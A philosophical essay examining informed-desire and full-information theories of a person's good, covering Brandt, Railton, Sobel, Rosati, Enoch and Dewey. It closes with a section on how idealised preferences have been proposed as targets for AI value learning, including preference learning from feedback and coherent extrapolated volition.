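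The economist John Harsanyi drew a similar distinction in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). A person's manifest preferences are the ones she shows in her behaviour, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. For example, a patient who demands antibiotics for a viral infection has a manifest preference for them, but presumably not a true one. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, wanted society to satisfy people's true preferences.

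David Lewis argued against equating desires with beliefs about goodness, but he thought value and desire were connected in another way. He held that a thing of the right kind is a value if and only if people would tend to value it under ideal conditions. For him, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A man who has read every study of fatherhood may still lack this acquaintance because he cannot imagine being a father.

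| | How the person improves | What counts | What it defines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Repeated, vivid thought about available facts | Desires that survive or appear | Rational desire, in place of "good" |
| Railton | Complete knowledge and faultless reasoning about means | What A+ would want A to want | What is good for A |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts, careful reasoning, a suitable state of mind | The preferences she would then have | True preferences |
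| Lewis | Fullest imaginative acquaintance | What she would then desire to desire | Values |

Only Harsanyi's definition mentions the person's state of mind. Smith cites Michael Stocker's observation that someone who is tired, ill or in despair may see all the good he could have and not want any of it. Mill was like this during his breakdown, and more facts would probably not have helped him. If A+ could be as depressed as Mill was, he might want nothing for A either, so Railton also needs something like Harsanyi's condition.

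### Why Railton needs two selves

Suppose a man is lost in a forest and wants a map. If he were fully informed, he would know the way out and would not want a map. So if his good were whatever he would want for himself when fully informed, a map would not be good for him. Railton avoids this result by distinguishing the actual man, A, from his fully informed self, A+. A+ wants no map for himself, but he can still want A to want one.

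Brandt's definition, which involves only one self, has trouble with curiosity. A woman halfway through a detective novel wants to know who the murderer is. If she turned to the last page, she would find out and stop wanting to know. Her desire therefore seems to fail Brandt's test, although it is much of what makes the book enjoyable. Brandt could say that the last page satisfies her desire rather than discrediting it, but under his definition the only test is whether the desire would survive full information.

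Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when he thinks about A. He treats this as a measurement problem, in which giving a person the information needed to find out his interests may change those interests. He adds that asking people to report or reflect on their ordinary preferences also tends to change their answers. The experiments in which students revised their choices between gambles support this.

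Railton explains why the lost man would care what an imaginary person wants for him, odd as that may seem. People already wonder whether what they want is good for them, usually because they suspect that they know too little or that one striking feature has captivated them. Such a person would worry more if he became convinced that, with full information, he would want himself not to want the thing. He would probably feel that this counted against acting on his desire. Railton concedes that reason and logic may not require this reaction. It is a fact about human psychology, and he thinks a naturalist can start from such facts.

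### Getting over a dislike of dogs

Suppose a woman of thirty cannot bear dogs. When she was three, a neighbour's terrier bit her, and she came to associate the terrier with pain because the two occurred close together. Psychologists call this contiguity conditioning. Her dislike then spread to other dogs because they looked like the terrier, which psychologists call stimulus generalisation. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Adrian Piper describes Brandt's procedure, cognitive psychotherapy, as essentially an attempt to modify childhood associations learned in these two ways.

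The woman would still dislike dogs even if she didn't think about their likely effects. Brandt calls such an aversion intrinsic, and he is mainly interested in intrinsic desires and aversions. Few people doubt that facts can change desires and aversions that aren't intrinsic.

To test her aversion, she would do the following:

1. She gathers the available information. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, quotes Brandt as including whatever the science of the day accepts, factual claims that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic.
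2. She picks out what is relevant, meaning any information that would have a specific effect on her aversion if she thought about it. News that made her too gloomy to want anything at all would not count.
3. She represents the information vividly. Instead of reciting that most dogs never bite anyone, she pictures her friend's old spaniel asleep by the fire.
4. She does this at an appropriate time, presumably when she is about to visit the friend and starts to feel the dislike.
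5. She repeats the exercise many times.

During the treatment, nobody she looks up to may tell her to get over it, and nobody may call her silly, reward her or teach her to relax. Brandt excludes these influences because they could introduce somebody else's values. If her aversion would fade under the treatment, it is irrational now, even if she never tries it.

A simple model of learning, which is not Brandt's own, shows why he expects it to fade. Suppose the strength of her aversion is 10, and that the real drawbacks of dogs, such as hair, noise and a small risk of bites, support an aversion of 1. If each repetition closes a fifth of the remaining gap, her aversion after *n* repetitions is:

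1 + 9 × 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>

This comes to about 3.9 after five repetitions and 1.1 after twenty. But her love of swimming should survive, because thinking about swimming reminds her of pleasures it really brings.

Brandt describes four sources of mistaken desires: false beliefs, artificial teaching by parents and society, generalisation from untypical examples, and early deprivation. The woman has generalised from an untypical dog. A man who cannot stop hoarding food because he grew up hungry would be an example of early deprivation.

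Sennett points out that many of the therapies Brandt cites as evidence combined facts with relaxation or hypnosis, perhaps because people take in information about their desires better when they are relaxed. So it is hard to tell how much the facts achieved by themselves. He also wonders why Brandt keeps vividness, repetition and timing, which don't seem to be matters of fact or logic either. Drugs, rewards and punishments can change desires too, and Sennett asks why a response to facts should reveal more about a desire than a response to drugs does. Brandt could answer that only facts can show a person something about what she wants, but then what they show would matter, not just whether the desire fades.

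### Facts that do too little and facts that do too much

Suppose the woman's sister was bitten by the same terrier and learned her aversion so thoroughly that it stays at 10 however many repetitions she goes through. She has the same facts in mind as her sister, and dogs are no worse for her, but Brandt counts her aversion as rational. He accepts this result, saying that desires people learned so firmly in early life that nothing can extinguish them "qualify as rational".

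Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, because it also implies that the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers, or of an alcoholic who has lost his job, family and friends, are rational. He suggests treating desires that knowing the facts doesn't change as neither rational nor irrational, and this seems an improvement. Brandt could add that drinking may be irrational even if the craving is not. If the alcoholic also wants his children back, and this desire would be stronger than the craving when he had the facts vividly in mind, he has reason not to drink. But if the craving would still be stronger, Brandt has no grounds left for criticizing his drinking.

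Piper traces the difficulty to a choice Mill also faced. Mill's competent judges might make a pleasure higher by choosing it, or they might choose it because they can tell it is higher. Piper thinks Mill meant the second. For Brandt, though, a desire is rational simply because it survives reflection, whatever the reason. She also thinks Brandt's account of relevance is circular, since he counts information as relevant if it affects a desire, and expects it to affect the desire if it is relevant. On this account, if an article about liver damage has no effect on a drinker's desire for oblivion, the article is irrelevant to that desire, even if everybody else thinks it is relevant.

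Changing Brandt's definition of relevance would not rule out the drinker's desire. Even if the article counted as relevant, he would read it, think about it vividly and want oblivion as much as before. A more serious problem with the definition is that it counts facts as relevant when they change a desire but have no bearing on whether it is a good one.

Allan Gibbard raised this kind of objection in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Hubin's *Irrational Desires* (1991) gives two examples. A man wants tripe for dinner, but would lose his appetite if he kept vividly imagining where it came from. A woman wants to spend her life with someone, but would not want to if she knew every thought that person had ever had. She will never know those thoughts, and Hubin sees no reason for her to leave.

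Hubin thinks Brandt should ask whether a person ought to keep a desire after learning the facts, not whether she would keep it. An investor who wants shares in a company that is about to crash should give up that desire, because she wants the shares only to make money. The facts about tripe give the man no such reason to stop wanting it, and he may lose the desire just because he is squeamish.

A defender of Brandt could reply that squeamishness is itself an aversion, and that enough cognitive psychotherapy might remove it. Medical students, for example, get used to dissecting bodies. The man might lose his appetite after ten minutes of thinking about tripe and recover it after ten hours. But this depends on whether his squeamishness wears out before his desire for tripe does, and Hubin sees no reason to expect that it would.

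Railton's account, which separates A from his fully informed self, A+, handles the couple better. A+ knows all the partner's thoughts and may find them unbearable, but he has to decide what to want for A, who will never hear them. He can want A to stay if he can set aside his own disgust.

Velleman objects that the same facts can affect people's desires differently depending on whether they are represented in words, pictures or metaphors. Suppose a man wants a motorcycle. Reading the accident rate in a table may leave his desire unchanged, watching a film of a crash may destroy it, and hearing someone compare riding to flying may strengthen it. Brandt needs to say which way of representing the facts is ideal, and Velleman argues that none is.

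Brandt could require the man to use every form of representation, but that would leave open how long he should spend on each. Or Brandt could require the desire to survive whichever form the man used. Then one sufficiently horrible film could make nearly any desire irrational, including the desire for a life-saving operation. Brandt might try to exclude metaphors, as he excludes evaluative language, because they can convey values. But a film-maker's choice of what to show can also convey values, and even the table leaves out what riding is like.

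Nearly every desire has some accident in its history, so a determined person might be able to weaken almost any of them. Brandt replies that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated thought "would actually diminish it". In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper objects that "would actually" still refers to an imaginary case. This seems too quick, because what would happen in an imaginary case differs from what is merely conceivable. A sugar lump that nobody ever puts in tea would dissolve if someone did, while it is only conceivable that it would turn to gold. But chemists have dissolved a great deal of sugar, and hardly anyone has put a desire through Brandt's full procedure. Piper's stronger objection is that Brandt needs to know some of the results in advance, because he goes on to claim that benevolent desires are rational.

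### Where Dewey would disagree

According to Anderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, informed-desire theories come closer than any others to Dewey's account. Dewey described the good as the object of desires that people approve of in calm, informed reflection. But he did not think reflection had a final stage at which a person would have all the information, because circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining new ways to live. Anderson adds that learning is part of what makes a human life good, so anyone who skipped to the end of inquiry would miss part of the good they were looking for.

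Railton can answer the point about learning, because A+ can want A to go on learning. Brandt avoids the idea of a final stage by asking only for available information, but this makes the rationality of a desire depend on the state of science. A man who smoked in 1920 could have completed Brandt's procedure without the later evidence about lung cancer. His desire to smoke might have counted as rational, though cigarettes were already harming him and were bad for him on Railton's definition.

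Brandt's procedure takes place entirely in thought, unlike Dewey's trials. This is risky because people can misjudge how an experience will change what they like, as they did when they tried to predict how eating yoghurt for a week would change their liking for it. Railton's A+ has perfect powers of imagination and would not make this mistake, but nobody can consult him. People need evidence to find out what he would advise, and much of it comes from trying things, as it did for Lonnie.

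Dewey's method can therefore help people apply Railton's definition. The definition, in turn, explains how a trial can mislead. If an addict has stopped caring about everything he lost, he judges heroin favourably, but A+, his fully informed self, would know what the drug had done to his judgement.

Dewey and today's informed-desire theorists disagree more deeply about character. Anderson says that most of these theorists keep a person's character fixed and improve only her beliefs and reasoning. Dewey also examines her character, by asking what an impartial observer could approve of. Anderson sums up Dewey's view by saying that the good is what good people desire, meaning people with foresight and wide sympathies.

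Railton accepts that some people may have objective interests in things that others find repulsive. He would call a cruel desire morally bad and a philistine one aesthetically bad, but he doesn't rule out that satisfying either could be good for the person who has it. He thinks it would be wishful to assume that nobody's flourishing depends on anything unattractive. Harsanyi allows that people's true preferences may include malice and envy, but he excludes such preferences when he adds up what is good for society.

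Railton can say that the man who delights in his neighbours' misfortunes would lose something by giving up this pleasure, and that he ought to give it up anyway. This seems clearer than denying that he would lose anything. Dewey's view also requires a way to recognise good people without already knowing which desires are good.

Anderson's charge is only partly fair to Railton, because A+ can criticise A's character. He may want A to acquire new tastes or to stop wanting something, and desires about desires allow the same kind of criticism in Lewis's account. But A+ starts with A's character. If A is cruel and full information does not make him kinder, A+ may see nothing wrong with A's cruelty except that it sometimes gets A into trouble.

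Brandt offers a definition to replace "good", whereas Dewey, on Anderson's reading, treats what people want and approve of wanting after inquiry as evidence of what is good. Suppose the woman still dislikes dogs after considering every fact available to her. On Brandt's account, her dislike is rational until someone learns something new about dogs. Dewey would say that she has good reason to trust it for now, but that she could still be wrong, and a month with her friend's spaniel might show her that she was.

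Dewey's approach leaves room for error that Brandt's definition rules out, but it doesn't make clear what the evidence is evidence of. Railton's answer is the facts about a person and her situation. He wants these facts to hold whatever anyone thinks, and they guide A+'s advice. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) argues that the analysis will struggle to meet all its goals. If Railton is right about the facts, what A+ wants for the woman is also evidence of what is good for her, but unlike her month with the spaniel, it could never mislead her.

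## Is there one answer to what a fully informed person would want?

Railton writes as if each person had one fully informed self, A+, who would give one set of advice. Several philosophers came to doubt this in the 1990s, and David Sobel called the approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994).

### Living one life and then another

crazy88 and a co-author summarise the argument in a post on the forum LessWrong. Sobel starts from two claims: that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave her unable to judge another without bias. He illustrated the problem with first kisses. An adviser who needed to know what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like could have only one of them as a first kiss.

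Suppose Hannah is 25 and can either take over her aunt's sheep farm or join a touring orchestra. A version of her lives both lives, one after the other, and rates each out of ten. She finds the farm slow and lonely if she has already spent years touring, and finds touring a little noisy if she has already spent years on the farm.

| | Rating if lived first | Rating if lived second |
|---|---|---|
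| Farm | 7 | 3 |
| Orchestra | 6 | 5 |

If she farms first, she rates the farm at 7 and the orchestra at 5, so she advises Hannah to farm. If she tours first, she rates the orchestra at 6 and the farm at 3, so she advises Hannah to tour. Either way she has lived both lives, but her advice depends on which she lived first.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a careful ice cream test that deals with this by having tasters clear their palates between flavours and try them in different orders. There are two sensible ways to correct Hannah's ratings for order, and they favour different lives. We could average her ratings over the two orders, which gives the farm 5 and the orchestra 5.5. Or we could count only the ratings for lives lived first, because the real Hannah will come to whichever life she chooses without having lived the other. Those ratings favour the farm by 7 to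 6.

The 7 and the 6 also come from different people, one who has only farmed and one who has only toured, and a point may not mean the same to both. Somebody who knows both lives has to compare them. Sobel considers an adviser who lives one life, forgets it, lives the next as if it were her first, and finally gets all her memories back. The forgetting would keep each experience fresh. But in the end she would remember the lambing season as a woman who has also played in forty cities, and she might not be able to appreciate it as she did at the time. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane. We could insist that the adviser stay sane, but perhaps anybody who could stay sane through it would be too unlike Hannah to speak for her.

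Hannah's outlook will also change as she gets older, so a fully informed Hannah of 25 and a fully informed Hannah of 60 may disagree. It would be arbitrary to listen to only one of them, and combining their advice requires some way to trade one's preferences against the other's. (In a proposal meant for AI design, crazy88 and the co-author suggest that many versions of a person could vote, though they allow that this may not work as a definition of value.)

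A defender of full information can accept that some pairs of lives have no ranking. Suppose Hannah could also spend her life working off a debt to a violent moneylender, and that she would rate this life at 1 whenever she lived it. She would rate it below both the farm and the orchestra, whatever order she experienced them in. The defender can say that one life is better for Hannah than another if she would rate it higher after every reasonable way of acquainting her with both. This would rank a great many pairs of lives but leave some unranked, including the farm and the orchestra. The unranked pairs don't show that no life is better than another, just as borderline cases of baldness don't show that no men are bald.

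This seems the best reply, and Sobel himself still thought in 2009 that informed-desire accounts of well-being were the most plausible. But Hannah didn't need a fully informed self to tell her to avoid the moneylender, and the theory may offer no advice about the farm and the orchestra, which is what she wanted help with.

### Would the adviser think the person better off dead?

Sobel also worries that an adviser with perfect knowledge and reasoning might look at the actual person's life and conclude that she would be better off dead. This could sometimes be good advice, for example if she faced years of agony, but Sobel's concern is that the adviser might give it to someone whose life is going fairly well. crazy88 and the co-author compare the adviser to a man looking at the life he would have after an accident that severely damaged his mind. He might find that life unbearable mainly because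 of how much he had lost, and so be a poor judge of how good it was in itself.

Railton can reply that A+ knows everything about A, including that A has never had A+'s powers and does not miss them. A+ is also supposed to say what he would want if he were in A's condition, not whether he would enjoy swapping places. This reply works if A+ can set his own standards aside, but Railton admits that A+ may not be able to.

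We could stipulate that A+ can do it, but this is harder to accept given Sobel's remark, quoted in Murphy (1999), that the limitations which full-information theorists remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Hannah has about forty working years, and if she farms for thirty of them she may love the farm partly because she gave up music for it. An adviser who can live every life has never had to give one up, so he could know that Hannah feels this way and still be unable to care about the farm as she does.

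### Whose advice is it?

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati (1995) calls the fully informed self an "Ideal Advisor", who is supposed to have an overview of all the lives a person could lead. Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's two main objections in a review.

One problem is that the adviser's wishes may have no authority for the person he advises. Suppose a man freely tells his friends about their faults. To understand how much this hurts them, his adviser has to be able to feel for them. But if the man has no empathy himself, he may not care that an empathetic version of him would want him to be more tactful. Norlin compares him to a woman who hates chocolate and so has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

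Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reports that Rosati was unsure how strong this objection is. She allowed that the adviser need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as his point of view speaks to the concerns that led the person to seek advice. The tactless man may not care about his friends' feelings, but he may wonder why they no longer invite him anywhere, and his adviser can answer that question.

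Rosati also complained that full-information theorists identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of her motives. For example, if the tactless man admires his grandmother's kindness, his adviser can appeal to that admiration even though the man is not kind himself. This is a good reply for anyone who has such ideals, but the adviser's appeal will not move a man who admires nobody's kindness.

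Shemmer raises a different difficulty for Railton, who doesn't say what standards A+ should use to decide what A should want. Suppose A+ wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A. We would suspect A+ of wanting to see A suffer, rather than conclude that hard work is good for A. So A+ must wish A well, but to wish someone well is to want what is good for him, and that is what Railton is trying to define.

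Railton could try to avoid the circle by having A+ expect to take A's place, so that A+ would have ordinary selfish reasons to give good advice. This would help with most people, but some people despise themselves, and full information might not change that.

Rosati's other objection is that no single adviser could appreciate all of a person's possible lives. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream doesn't change a woman's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity affects which feelings she will develop. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. Someone who could appreciate both would have to change her personality to suit each life, and Rosati thinks she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

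Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests a more modest theory, in which "full information" means everything the person herself can know, so her adviser could keep her character. But the tactless man's adviser would then understand his friends' feelings no better than the man himself can, so the advice would leave out what he most needs to hear and be easier for him to accept as a result.

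### Why should more information make a desire better?

Loeb thinks full-information theories appeal to people because they seem to fit two intuitions. One is that a person's good must be connected with what motivates her. The other, which he calls epistemic, is that motives improve when they become better informed. He argues that no single theory can fit both. The case of the tactless man illustrates how they can conflict, since the more his adviser knows about other people's feelings, the less the advice may move the man.

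The epistemic intuition also needs some defence. Better information improves a belief, but if Hume is right that a desire doesn't represent anything, it is not clear why information should improve a desire for something as an end.

David Enoch makes this point in "Why Idealize?" (2005), and Sobel summarises his argument. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to replace a flat watch battery, because the time doesn't depend on what her watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. But if the time were whatever her watch showed, the watch would be right even with a flat battery, and she would have no reason to replace the battery. Similarly, if things are good whether or not anyone wants them, people should want to be well informed so that they can find out which things are good. But if a person's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to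 replace her actual desires with informed ones.

Enoch thinks it is not enough for a defender to say that informed desires give more plausible results, because a theorist could adjust the conditions until they produced whatever results he wanted. A defender could also point out that people already try to imagine their options more fully before they decide. Enoch answers that they do so because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He grants that his argument does not refute philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that many of the theory's best-known defenders do this.

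Sobel's own reply is that an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object. In his example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. She wants to marry him in one sense, but in another she wants a marriage she can't have, because the one she imagines is nothing like the one she would get. If she knew what living with him was like and still wanted to marry him, she would want the marriage as it really is. So a theorist who thinks that desires make things good has a reason to prefer informed ones, without assuming that some things are already good. Similarly, someone can run the ice cream test without knowing in advance which flavour the taster ought to prefer.

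Enoch also argues that only a person's actual desires connect her with her good in a way that isn't alienating. Sobel thinks this is far too strict, since visitors to a town ask local people where to eat without feeling that the answers threaten their identity.

This answers Enoch well when a person has a false picture of what she wants. It also explains why some facts should not count, such as the facts about bacteria that put a man off his favourite cheese, since he already knew what eating it was like. But suppose Hannah has toured first and now finds the farm lonely. Her picture of the farm is accurate, because it really would be lonely for someone who has spent years among musicians. She would also have been right to expect to love it at 25. Both preferences are truly for or against the farm, so Sobel's reply doesn't tell us which of them should settle what is good for her.

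Hubin tries to do without imaginary desires. He starts from what a person actually wants for its own sake. If getting something disappoints her, he takes that as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. On this account, the woman wanted a happy marriage all along and was mistaken only about how to get one. This is close to Hume's view, and it makes the role of information easy to explain. It works less well for someone like Hannah, who may not yet have a settled desire that would decide between the farm and the orchestra.

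### Choosing how to idealise

Even if informed desires are better, we still have to specify how the person should become informed. Shemmer imagines a man whose fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion. The information allows him to convert but does not require it, so another version of him with the same information might remain an atheist. The convert wants the actual man to pray, but the atheist does not.

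Some philosophers who are otherwise sympathetic to idealisation think this problem is widespread. Suppose a man has saved enough either to buy a boat or to pay for a new ward at an eye hospital. He would buy the boat if he spent a year calmly studying the facts at home, but he would pay for the ward if he spent that year among the patients, even though he would learn the same facts either way. People who prefer the calm year will say that strong feelings distort judgement, while those who prefer the hospital will say that nobody takes blindness seriously without feeling something about it. They disagree about how much other people's suffering should affect him, so choosing either method already involves a value judgement.

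If there were an independent fact about what the man should do, we could in principle find out which method was better at discovering it. But a theorist who defines the man's good as whatever the ideal method produces can't appeal to such a fact to choose between methods.

He could instead let the man choose the method. But the man may have no settled view about methods, and some people have terrible ones. A member of a sect might want his ideal self never to read anything by the sect's critics. Asking which method the man would choose if he were better informed raises the same question again, because we would need to know which method of informing him to use for that choice. Looking for a method that people approve of afterwards doesn't help either, because a recruit who has spent a year being indoctrinated will probably approve of the indoctrination.

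The defender's best hope is that the reasonable methods mostly give the same answers. They probably all imply that Lonnie should drink clear fluids, and that nobody should burn his savings for fun. Nobody has put a person through all of these methods to see how far the agreement extends. They seem likely to give different answers about how someone should divide his money between himself and strangers, which is the kind of question people most want guidance on.

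### Letting the actual person decide

More information can widen a person's choices as well as narrow them. Hannah has vaguely thought of starting a vineyard, but would drop the idea if she knew how cold the valley gets in spring. She has never thought of repairing church organs, but if she knew what the work was like, she might want to do it as much as anything else. So there may be at least three ideal Hannahs, a farmer, a musician and an organ repairer, each fully informed and with perfectly consistent desires.

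Choosing the ideal Hannah who is most like Hannah as she is now would give her present outlook special authority, although people turn to ideal advisers because they suspect that their present outlook is mistaken. It would also require a way to measure likeness, since the farmer may keep more of Hannah's present desires while the musician keeps the strongest ones. If the ideal Hannahs voted instead, the winner could depend on the voting rule, and the real Hannah might reasonably be unmoved by the result, especially if those on the winning side had voted for incompatible reasons.

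Another proposal is to let the actual Hannah choose which of her ideal selves to trust, since she can judge only from her current point of view. This puts the badly informed Hannah back in charge, but her ignorance can do less harm than before because some fully informed version of her would want each of the lives she is choosing from for her. People already do something similar. For example, a young lawyer may look at the partners in her firm and turn down a promotion because she does not want to become like them.

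This proposal gives Hannah an answer, but one she partly chooses rather than discovers. When she rules out the vineyard, she learns something about the valley and about what she would like. When she picks the farm over the orchestra, no further fact about her ideal selves makes her right, since one of them would have advised her to tour. The choice also changes her later ideal selves, because once she has bought a flock and moved in with her aunt, any fully informed version of her will have sheep and an aunt who relies on her. Kierkegaard may have been in much the same position when he chose between Regine Olsen and his books.

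### How much of this applies to Dewey?

Dewey avoids several of these problems because he doesn't define the good by what anyone would want at the end of inquiry. On his view, nobody has to take in all of Hannah's possible lives at once. Her adviser is Hannah herself a year later, not a stranger with superhuman powers. The later Hannah remembers why she tried the farm and is unlikely to wish her earlier self dead.

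The order of experience still matters, because real trials also come one after another. Hannah will go through only one order and will never find out what she would have learned from the other. Dewey's partial answer is that a trial is supposed to solve the problem a person has at the time. If Hannah has toured for ten years and is tired of it, she wants to know whether the farm would suit a woman who has toured for ten years, and the rating of 3 correctly indicates that it would not. The rating of 7 is the answer to a different question, which she might have asked at 25. But at 25 she has to choose between two lives she has not lived, and by the time she has learned much from either, she will have changed.

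Loeb's question applies to Dewey too, since Dewey needs to explain why a desire that has survived a trial is better than the one it replaced. He can defend himself with Enoch's example of the watch when the trial has something to detect, such as whether ice cream makes a woman ill. The question is harder for him to answer in cases where he thinks people partly construct the value as they go along.

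A person examining his desires also has to choose a method for testing them. A monk might test his by whether they survive prayer and obedience to his abbot, rather than by acting on them and comparing the results. Dewey could say that people should keep the methods that have turned out well. But the monk may count a quiet and obedient life as a good result, while Dewey would probably count it as a waste of the monk's intelligence. Neither has to start from a neutral position, and either could change his mind after trying the other's method for a year, but they would still have to agree on how to judge that year.

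## How have idealised preferences been proposed as a goal for AI?

Dewey and the monk can each keep to their own method, but someone who builds a powerful AI system to serve them both has to decide what it should aim at. One approach is value learning, in which the system tries to infer what people value from their behaviour, statements or feedback. The alternative is to give the system a list of values, but such lists tend to leave something out. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* mentions a list by the philosopher William Frankena that starts with life, consciousness, health and pleasure and has at least 25 more items, but is surely still incomplete.

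### Learning from choices

Developers of chatbots commonly use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the system's answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they will favour, and the developers then train the system to give answers that score well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that this method treats choices as evidence of utility, while allowing for some carelessness. It assumes that the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to

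*e*<sup>*β*E[*U*(*c*)]</sup>

where E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of the choice and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a woman values tea at 2 and coffee at 1. If *β* is 0, she picks at random. If it is 1, she picks tea 73% of the time, and if it is 3, 95% of the time. The AI system works backwards from how often she picks tea to how much she values it.

But her choices fit more than one explanation. If we reverse the sign of *β* and of both utilities, the formula gives the same percentages but describes a woman who prefers coffee and nearly always picks the drink she likes less. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to rule out silly ones like this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the system assume people reason sensibly with limited time and attention. It could then recognise a failed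 plan as a failure, and give more weight to choices that people had thought about for longer.

### Water or bleach

People also choose badly because they have the facts wrong. In an example from crazy88 and a co-author, a man wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains water, but it contains bleach. An AI system that went only by his choice might pass him the glass.

The simplest repair is to keep his values and replace his beliefs. If *p*(*s*) is the probability that the situation is *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how much he values doing *a* in that situation, then the expected utility of *a* is

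EU(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

The man and the AI each do this sum with their own probabilities. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the glass contains bleach, while the AI, which saw someone fill the glass from a bleach bottle, puts the chance at 99%. The utilities are invented.

| | If the glass holds water | If it holds bleach | Expected utility, his beliefs | Expected utility, AI's beliefs |
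|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink from the glass | 10 | −1,000 | 8.99 | −989.9 |
| Get water from the tap | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drink nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The man should drink from the glass given his own beliefs, but he should go to the tap given the AI's, so the AI brings him tap water, which is what he wanted all along. Jeffrey's model of the woman with the stomach ache also changed the probabilities and left the values alone. Using the AI's beliefs helps only if they are better than the man's. If the AI mistook lemonade for bleach, for example, it would annoy him.

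The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described this repair in a comment on the post. He wanted an account of what people value that a programmer could use, at least in principle. He compared philosophers' definitions to a student's advice that a chess program should make "good moves", meaning wise, well-informed moves that nobody will later regret. The advice is true, but the programmer needs a way to check whether a position is a win. A computer could replace one set of probabilities with another.

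### Where beliefs end and values begin

The repair assumes that the AI can distinguish the man's beliefs from his values. But he might reach for the glass either because he doesn't know it holds bleach or because he does know and wants to die. In the first case, the AI should take the glass away because he has made a mistake. That reason doesn't apply in the second case, since he knows what is in the glass. The AI might find out which is true by talking to him, or by noticing that he has just booked a holiday, which suggests he doesn't want to die.

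Some values are hard to separate from beliefs, even for the person who has them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that concepts such as health, beauty and humour both describe and evaluate things. If a woman wants to be healthy and believes that health means being thin, a doctor who corrects her could be changing either her belief about health or what she wants.

Dewey's account of ends raises a deeper doubt. Suppose the man who needs a suit for interviews sends an AI system to buy it. The AI knows everything about the fabrics and prices, and knows from his past purchases that he cares more about durability and cheapness than about style, so it buys the plain suit. Dewey would point out that if the man had gone to the shop himself, he might have come to care more about style and bought the stylish one. Even with no false beliefs about the suits, the AI relied on priorities that he might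 have revised in the course of choosing.

A follower of Hume could reply that the man already had values for whole suits, and that the AI should have used those. If he did, the AI would only need to correct his beliefs, but if he formed those values in the shop, it would also have to predict how his values would develop. Yudkowsky accepts that an accurate model of how a person makes decisions would be very messy, and that extracting consistent values from it would take more than supplying the right facts.

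### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had already proposed a more ambitious goal for a machine far more intelligent than people. The machine should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wished to be. He soon added a note saying that the text had gone out of date in two days but was still not too far wrong.

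Arbital carries a later version, which extrapolates what a person wants in three directions:

- **Knowledge.** A friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, because your friend would ask for it if she could see inside.
- **Arguments.** A man who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation.
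- **Self-knowledge and self-control.** A campaigner against green shoes believes that he acts out of goodness. If he could see how much bitterness he feels towards people who wear them, he might stop.

The lemonade case, like the bleach case, only requires correcting the person's beliefs. The other two cases also let his aims change. But Arbital leaves open which part of a person should control the rest when he gains self-control. If the man's anger at the Capulets is calm and settled while his pity comes in bursts, more self-control might make him more effective at taking revenge.

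The word "coherent" refers to how the machine should handle disagreement among people's extrapolated wishes. It should act where those wishes largely agree and otherwise leave things alone. Nearly everyone would want it to stop another machine from turning them into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should leave that choice to them. It would also consider how strongly people care, not just how many hold each view. If a few people cared strongly about protecting animals and most people cared only slightly about the benefits of hurting them, the minority's wishes could prevail.

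If the calculation found hardly any agreement, Arbital advises suspecting the method. This is reasonable for a result like "people don't mind becoming paperclips", but Arbital also warns against trying a dozen methods in turn. The first method to pass inspection would probably have faults that nobody could see.

Yudkowsky uses the history of morals to argue for giving an AI extrapolated values rather than people's current ones. If the ancient Greeks had built an AI and given it their own values, Arbital suggests, it would have aimed at glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to specify which kinds of change count as progress, such as those that come from learning facts or hearing more arguments. People who disagree about values might still agree on such a procedure, much as two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on an experiment to measure it.

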